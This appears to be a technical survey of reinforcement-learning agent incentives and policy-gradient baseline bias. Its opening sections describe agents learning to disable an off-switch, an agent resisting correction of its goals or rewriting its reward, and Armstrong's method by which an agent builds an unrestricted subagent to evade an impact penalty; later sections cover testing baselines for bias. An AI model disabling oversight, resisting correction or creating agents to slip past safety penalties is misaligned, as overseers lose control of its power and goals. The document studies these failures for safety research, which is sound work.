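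Ignoring modifications is not always safe. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off-switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa alternated between disabling the off-switch and leaving it alone, possibly because of the fixed learning rate.

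A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the program records. If Q-learning records the movement that the drunk agent chose, the random stumble becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid whisky. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to make clear that the agent can see the state, but not the modification, when it decides.

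The choice of record also affects whether a baseline cancels. Suppose a robot chooses to continue 90% of the time, and a supervisor changes half of those choices to stopping. The robot then continues 45% of the time and stops 55% of the time. If every reward is zero and the baseline is 1, a policy-gradient program that records the executed actions changes the log-odds of continuing by an average of

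0.45 × (−1) × 0.1 + 0.55 × (−1) × (−0.9) = +0.45

even though there is nothing to learn. If the program records the chosen actions, the average is zero. But the program then treats the supervisor as part of the environment, so the robot can learn to avoid places where the supervisor intervenes.

### Judging a change of goals

An agent that can rewrite its own program can change the goals it uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of evaluating such a change. A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the goals it will have at that time. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current goals, but an ignorant agent assumes that it will keep acting on its current policy, while a realistic agent predicts how the change will alter its behaviour.

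In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 per step once it stops trying. It can make one more good move on the step when it changes its goal, and γ is 0.9.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
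| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent to changing it, and the realistic agent refuses to change it. Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, always setting its score to the maximum is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it does not foresee how modifying itself will affect its behaviour. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it switches to will also act optimally by its original goals in the situations it actually reaches.

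Their analysis also shows how a constant offset can give an agent an incentive to alter its own rewards. Suppose the chess agent can add 0.3 to each of its future scores without changing which moves are best. The hedonistic agent's value rises from 5 to 8, while the other two agents' values stay at 5. Only policies that include the change receive the constant, whereas in an ordinary continuing task every policy receives it. A hedonistic agent would have the same incentive to lower a baseline subtracted from its own rewards, if it could.

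In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already proved that an agent will not change its goals if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt and colleagues removed the need for a strict increase, so their result also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

These proofs are about ideal agents that know exactly how each action would change them. They do not treat ordinary learning as self-modification, because a Q-learning program follows one fixed rule for turning experience into actions, even as its estimates change. They also do not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won. A realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or learns new values.

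### Building another agent to avoid a penalty

Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can often avoid the penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) by building a second agent, because the penalty depends only on how well the first agent could pursue the auxiliary goals.

In his grid world, robot A earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is for any robot to press a red button. Suppose A starts eight steps from the red button, pressing it is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalty uses the inaction reference. A's initial ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

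| Situation | A's ability to have the red button pressed | Change from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A stays where it started | 0.43 | 0 |
| A moves to one step from the button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Robot B is one step away and obeys A | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Robot B is one step away and ignores A | 0.43 | 0 |

To avoid the penalty, A therefore has to give up control of B. It also has to program B not to press the red button, since otherwise A could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. The restriction on having the power to press the button thus becomes a weaker restriction on pressing it. If the red button stood for something dangerous, B could gain the power to use it without any penalty.

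Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is zero whenever A does nothing. Once B is active, A can stay idle forever, so only building B could incur a penalty. In Armstrong's example, A assembles B without legs, programs it to stay still for two turns and then attaches the legs. At every stage, A's quickest way to press the red button is to walk there itself, so its measured ability never changes.

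Forecasts make the escape harder but do not rule it out. If they assume that A follows some policy other than doing nothing, A can program B to preserve A's measured ability when A follows that policy and to act freely otherwise. This fails if the forecasts assume that A does nothing, because B can't distinguish them from what A really does. The penalty then works like the ordinary inaction reference from the moment A builds B, but B can still gain power that A does not control.

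A penalty for losing abilities is harder to avoid, because A has to keep its own abilities or keep control of B. Armstrong therefore expects the problem to undermine AUP much more than relative reachability. He also points out that A may not need a second robot, because if A can disable its own ability to turn while it walks, it can pass near the red button without gaining the power to press it.

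### Proposed repairs and objections

One proposed fix is to choose auxiliary goals that B is bound to affect. In a reply to Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a reader suggests rewarding every state except the one just before A builds B. The forecast stays in that state if A does nothing but contains other states if A builds B, so A is penalised for building B.

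Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a created agent, which he thinks may be impossible. The reader answered that the designer only has to identify the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. A designer who wants the agent to do anything useful must allow some penalty, and building B once may incur a smaller penalty than doing the task safely.

Another option is to measure what happens to the world instead of what A could do. An older proposal, "twenty billion questions", does this by comparing the expected values of a very large number of variables with their values in a reference world. If the reference is a world in which A never did anything, building B does not help A avoid the penalty, because the measure counts B's effects too. But with stepwise inaction and no forecasts, the penalty still disappears once A stops acting. The measure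 may also be so broad that A never does anything.

Some researchers would instead penalise A for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. The penalty would cover B's help, which makes that reward easier for A to earn. Critics object that this gives A no reason to avoid side effects unrelated to its task, such as breaking a vase. Depending on the penalty's weight, A might also do nothing useful or pursue the reward as if there were no penalty.

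The mechanism is clear in Armstrong's examples, but he worked them out by hand instead of training an agent to find the escape. He also gives a mathematical argument that A can in principle build B without restricting it much. He accepts in *In theory* that the most doubtful step is whether a real agent could complete every stage of construction without a penalty. One critic replies that simple impact measures have already worked in complex environments. That is evidence about ordinary side effects, and it would be relevant to Armstrong's argument only if the agents in those tests could have built helpers.

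Two papers from 2025 apply theories of corrigibility to created agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agents it creates, and any agents they create, also accept updates. The method lets the agent reject updates to itself and its descendants, so it no longer has a reason to create agents that resist updates. The method then penalises creating such agents. Under a stated condition, the agent loses no performance if nobody requests an update. But the proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions create agents that resist updates. This is close to the definition Armstrong doubts anyone can supply.

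*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives, putting deference to humans, preserving access to the off-switch and truthfulness ahead of a version of the AUP impact penalty, and the task reward last. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent which can create copies of itself will violate any of the safety objectives, even if it has learned them with small errors. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate them, because such a procedure could also predict whether any given program will stop, which is impossible (the halting problem). Over a fixed number of steps, however, an efficient randomised procedure can certify that an agent is safe.

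## How to measure baseline bias in a training run

An engineer can test an implementation on a tiny task by calculating the average update exactly and comparing it with the true gradient. On a larger task, the engineer can estimate the average update from a very large sample instead. The engineer can also retrain with shifted rewards to detect a changed objective, and with different baselines of equal variance to detect a skewed learning path.

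### Enumerating every sample

Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each of three answers, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. The policy's average reward is therefore 0.35.

The engineer first finds the true gradient without using a policy-gradient formula. Raising A's score by 0.01 changes the average reward to 0.351304, and lowering it by 0.01 changes it to 0.348704. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a gradient of 0.13 for A. The same calculation gives 0.045 for B and −0.175 for C.

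The engineer then passes every possible group of two answers through the program's own advantage and loss code, records the gradient before the optimiser changes it, and weights each gradient by the group's probability. The table shows how the three scores change when the program subtracts the group average.

| Group, in either order | Probability | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
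| A and B | 12% | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| A and C | 20% | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B and C | 30% | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Two identical answers | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | +0.065 | +0.0225 | −0.0875 |

The average is exactly half the true gradient, as expected for groups of two, and a leave-one-out baseline doubles it to the correct value. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the average changes are +0.16, +0.09 and −0.25. These are 1.23, 2 and 1.43 times the true values, and because the ratios differ, changing the step size can't correct them all.

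The finite-difference calculation has to use the objective the designer intends. Suppose both answers earn a bonus of 0.5 when they differ. The true gradient becomes 0.166, 0.069 and −0.235, but the bonus cancels within each group, so the program's update stays the same. An engineer who compared the update only with the gradient without the bonus would miss the error.

The test also needs at least two prompts with different success rates, since a single prompt can't show whether the code changes how much each prompt counts.

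Larger groups are still manageable because the order of the answers doesn't matter. Three answers in groups of eight give 6,561 ordered samples but only 45 combinations. Gao and colleagues checked their formulas this way and matched the finite-difference gradient to about one part in ten billion, so even a 0.1% error is too large to come from rounding.

### Estimating a reference gradient

A real language model has far too many possible answers to enumerate. The engineer can instead freeze the model and estimate a reference gradient from a very large fresh sample, using a method known to be unbiased, such as RLOO without clipping or normalisation. For a batch of n groups, the expected squared distance between the update and the true gradient is

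squared bias + V/n

where V is the variance of the update from one group. The table applies this to the three answers. The last two columns approximate the cosine between the update and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Groups | Squared error, leave-one-out | Squared error, group average | Squared error, divided by standard deviation | Cosine, first two methods | Cosine, divided |
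|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.0150 | 0.0299 | 0.910 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0126 | 0.0107 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0124 | 0.0088 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0124 | 0.0086 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Using ten times as many groups cuts the squared error to a tenth unless the method is biased, in which case the error levels off. A plot of the error against 1/n, where n is the number of groups, gives a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the squared bias. A test with few groups can be misleading because a biased method can have the smaller error. With a single group, the error is 0.038 for the biased group average and 0.103 for the unbiased leave-one-out method.

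Squared error also penalises an update that is merely too short. The group average ends with the largest error in the table, although its average update points in exactly the right direction. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, therefore measure direction separately. Their approximation for the expected cosine is

c / √(1 + ν/n)

Here c is the cosine between the method's average update and the true gradient. The noise scale ν is V divided by the squared length of the average update. Larger batches reduce ν/n but can't raise the cosine above c.

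The reference gradient for each frozen policy came from about two million attempts at a simulated control task, starting from 256 fixed states. Noise in the reference would look like bias in the method under test, so the sample was split in half and the two halves were compared. The cosine between them was at least 0.986, which implies a cosine of at least 0.996 between the combined reference and the true gradient for those states. Every method was tested on the same policy and states. The approximation predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on a pendulum task.

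On HalfCheetah, PPO's average updates were always less well aligned with the true gradient than those of GRPO without the division, but PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The better method can therefore depend on the batch size. Suppose one method has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, and another has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, where n counts single attempts. At 1,000 attempts per batch, the expected cosines are 0.64 and 0.45, so the first method is better despite its bias. At 100,000 attempts, they are 0.90 and 0.98. The second method is better above about 11,800 attempts.

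Language-model training on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but with 1,024 answers, GRPO scored 48.3 and the version of PPO that relied most on its critic scored 46.3. An engineer who compares two baselines at only one batch size may therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in bias, or the reverse.

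The gradient of a large language model has billions of entries, so comparing gradients directly takes a lot of computation. For a 3-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues compressed each answer's gradient into 65,536 numbers that approximately preserve the angles between gradients. They used these compressed gradients only to compare group sizes, so the evidence that bias explains their language-model results is indirect. When group size varies, the engineer should also keep the total number of answers fixed, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) does when measuring gradient error at four checkpoints on each of four datasets.

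### Shifting the rewards and retraining

In the next test, the engineer adds a constant c to every reward, repeats the training, and subtracts c before scoring the results. The task and the learner determine what should stay the same.

| Task and learner | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| One reward per answer, group baseline | Every update, given the same random draws |
| One reward per answer, fixed baseline, fresh data | The best policy and the average update, but not the scatter or the learning path |
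| One reward per answer, fixed baseline, old data without importance weights | Only the best policy |
| Continuing task, Q-learning with a table | The best policy, and every action too if the initial estimates rise by c/(1 − γ) |
| Continuing task, bootstrapping critic | The best policy, though updates differ until the critic has learned the shift |
| Continuing task, value-based centring | The best policy and, approximately, the learning curve |
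| Episodes of fixed length | The best policy |
| Episodes of varying length | Nothing for certain, unless the last reward shifts by c/(1 − γ) |

For a group baseline, the engineer can check the first row without retraining by running one batch through the code with and without a constant added to every reward. The constant should be small, because low-precision arithmetic can round away the differences between rewards. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 100 to rewards of 0 and 0.1 makes them equal. The engineer also has to add the constant to any fixed threshold in the method, such as the minimum baseline in CoRPO.

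Shifting the rewards can worsen a training result without changing the objective, because it can add noise to the updates. At the start of training on the pendulum task with five-step episodes, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with a group baseline. Most of the noise without a baseline came from the rewards' average level, which the group baseline removes. A learner without a baseline may therefore need a much larger batch after a shift, even if its average update is the same.

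Testing both +c and −c helps separate the causes. If episodes get longer with one shift and shorter with the other, the constant has probably changed the objective. If both shifts reduce performance by a similar amount in a continuing task, as in Wan and colleagues' robot experiments, the networks probably fit large values poorly. It also helps to include a task where the shift should change the agent's behaviour. With 0.3 added to every reward, for example, the robot with two exits should never leave. If it still leaves on step five, the code may be removing the shift, for instance by normalising rewards.

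### Varying the baseline at equal variance

To test the learning path, the engineer trains with pairs of baselines at equal distances ε above and below the minimum-variance baseline b*, the comparison that Chung and colleagues introduced. For a given policy, both raise the variance by the same amount,

ε² E[|∇ log π|²]

so variance can't explain any difference in their immediate effect. The engineer has to re-estimate b* as the policy changes, and should choose ε in proportion to the typical size of the advantages. Comparing the value function with b* is not an equivalent test, because the two generally differ in variance as well as level.

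If the code later subtracts the batch average from the advantages, both shifts cancel and the paired runs will be identical. The engineer therefore has to switch off that step and confirm that the measured variances match.

For each run, the engineer records the policy's entropy throughout training, the final return, and whether the run met a failure criterion fixed in advance. Committal behaviour should show up as an early fall in entropy and more failed runs. Averaging returns across runs can hide these failures, because nine good runs and one complete failure may have the same average as ten mediocre runs.

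Detecting rare failures requires many runs. Chung and colleagues observed failure rates from 5% to 22% in their two-armed task. If the true failure rate is 5%, five runs would show no failure 77% of the time, and the engineer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 22%, 13 runs would be enough.

### The case of action-dependent baselines

Between 2016 and 2018, several papers reported that baselines that depend on the action, with a correction to keep the update unbiased, greatly reduced variance and made learning faster. One reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, tested these claims by dividing the variance of the update into three parts:

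- **State:** the program visits only some of the possible states.
- **Action:** it tries only one action in each state it visits.
- **Later events:** it sees only one of the possible futures after that action.

A baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. Suppose that with an ordinary baseline this part is 1 and the other two are 0.5 and 8. Even a perfect action-dependent baseline would then lower the total only from 9.5 to 8.5.

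The researchers measured the part of the variance due to later events by running the simulator twice from the same state and action. If the two returns are R₁ and R₂, the average of R₁² − R₁R₂ is the variance of the return, because the runs are independent. They multiplied this by the squared direction factor and averaged over many states and actions.

On a simulated humanoid, later events caused most of the variance when training used plain returns. When a critic smoothed the returns, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the variance. But the baselines that networks learned left about the same variance whether or not they included the action, and far more than a perfect one would have.

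This left the reported gains unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the released code. In Q-Prop, the program divided the main part of the update by the standard deviation of the advantages but did not divide the correction. The delivery robot shows how much harm this can do. With its earlier forecasts of 2 and 0.5, the main part averages −0.175 and the correction is +0.375. The differences between returns and forecasts are −0.2 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Dividing only the main part gives

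−0.175/0.35 + 0.375 = −0.125

and the robot learns to stop. Dividing both parts gives +0.571, which has the right sign.

The bias helped Q-Prop. Over ten random seeds on the humanoid and HalfCheetah tasks, the released version beat TRPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Once the researchers divided both parts, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO. On a simple pole-balancing task, all three programs performed almost identically.

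The code for the method based on Stein's identity also trained its critic poorly, and the comparison included no separate baseline that depended only on the state. When Tucker and colleagues added one, it reduced variance about as much as the action-dependent baseline. The code also fitted its baseline to the same batch it then used for the update. A flexible enough network could memorise every return in the batch, which would leave nothing to learn from. This biased version did best on the humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

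In robot-control experiments, a third method, LAX, calculated advantages differently from the method it was compared with, and the reported variance was for an estimator that neither method used. After corrections, LAX did no better than a state-only baseline on the task tested.

The variance measurements also suggested a more effective change. Most critics did not account for the time left in an episode, so Tucker and colleagues had theirs predict an average reward per step and multiply it by the discounted time remaining. With this change, TRPO performed better than the versions with extra baselines on three robot tasks, over five seeds.

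The study shows that a higher score is poor evidence that a method is unbiased, and that a fair test gives the simpler baseline an equally well-trained critic. Action-dependent baselines may still help where a single action has a large effect, such as a step off a cliff. Tucker and colleagues could find the errors only because the code was public, and they released their own code as well.

### Isolating other causes

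Several common features of training code can hide the effect of a baseline or produce a similar one.

| Feature | Possible effect | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive optimiser | Largely cancels a change in the length of the update | Record gradients before the optimiser and repeat with plain gradient steps |
| Advantage normalisation | Cancels constant shifts and reweights prompts | Switch off the subtraction and the division separately |
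| Clipping | Removes some updates once the policy has moved | Make one update on each fresh batch |
| KL penalty | Adds a gradient of its own | Set its weight to zero or include it in the objective |
| Learning rate | Changes both speed and the risk of failure | Tune it separately for each baseline |
| Too few seeds | Makes luck look like an effect | Repeat the training and report every run |

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists three features of production code that its analysis omits: reward normalisation, importance weights for repeated updates, and the KL penalty. An engineer can start with all three switched off and restore them one at a time. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly simplifies its derivation by assuming one update per batch, so that the policy being trained is also the one that produced the answers.

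Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. Adam would largely hide the halved gradient in the three-answer example, so the engineer might wrongly conclude that the full group average and the leave-one-out baseline produce the same gradient.

The effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation depends on the rewards. Wei and colleagues note that with right-or-wrong rewards and at most 16 answers, a group containing both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can magnify the group. Continuous rewards have no such limit. On the pendulum task with 25-step episodes, the ratio between high and low group standard deviations grew from 22 to 657 during training, and GRPO with the division fell behind. On HalfCheetah, the ratio stayed at about 3 and the division made almost no difference.

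Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of the division in a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model answered four-option questions with a single letter, so they could read its exact probabilities. With a diversity bonus and groups of four, they calculated that the best option should end with a probability of 87.5% without the division and 68.6% with it. The model trained with the division reached 69.5%. Clipping mattered less in their simulation, where the difference between the final and predicted policies, summed over all answers, was at most 0.025 with four updates per batch and 0.074 with eight.

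Two methods' results may also differ because one has moved the model further from its starting point. In the open-ended writing test with two samples per prompt, GRPO had moved further from the original model than Team-GRPO, as measured by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints at equal KL divergence instead of after equal numbers of steps, Team-GRPO's lead fell from 1.91 to 1.12 distinct answers out of ten, so the extra movement accounts for only part of the gap.

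Repeated evaluations can't replace repeated training runs. Wei and colleagues also trained language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO with smaller batches, and the two methods tied at the largest batch size. They trained each model once and tested it eight times, so the error bars show how much a model's score varies between tests, but not how much it might vary between training runs.
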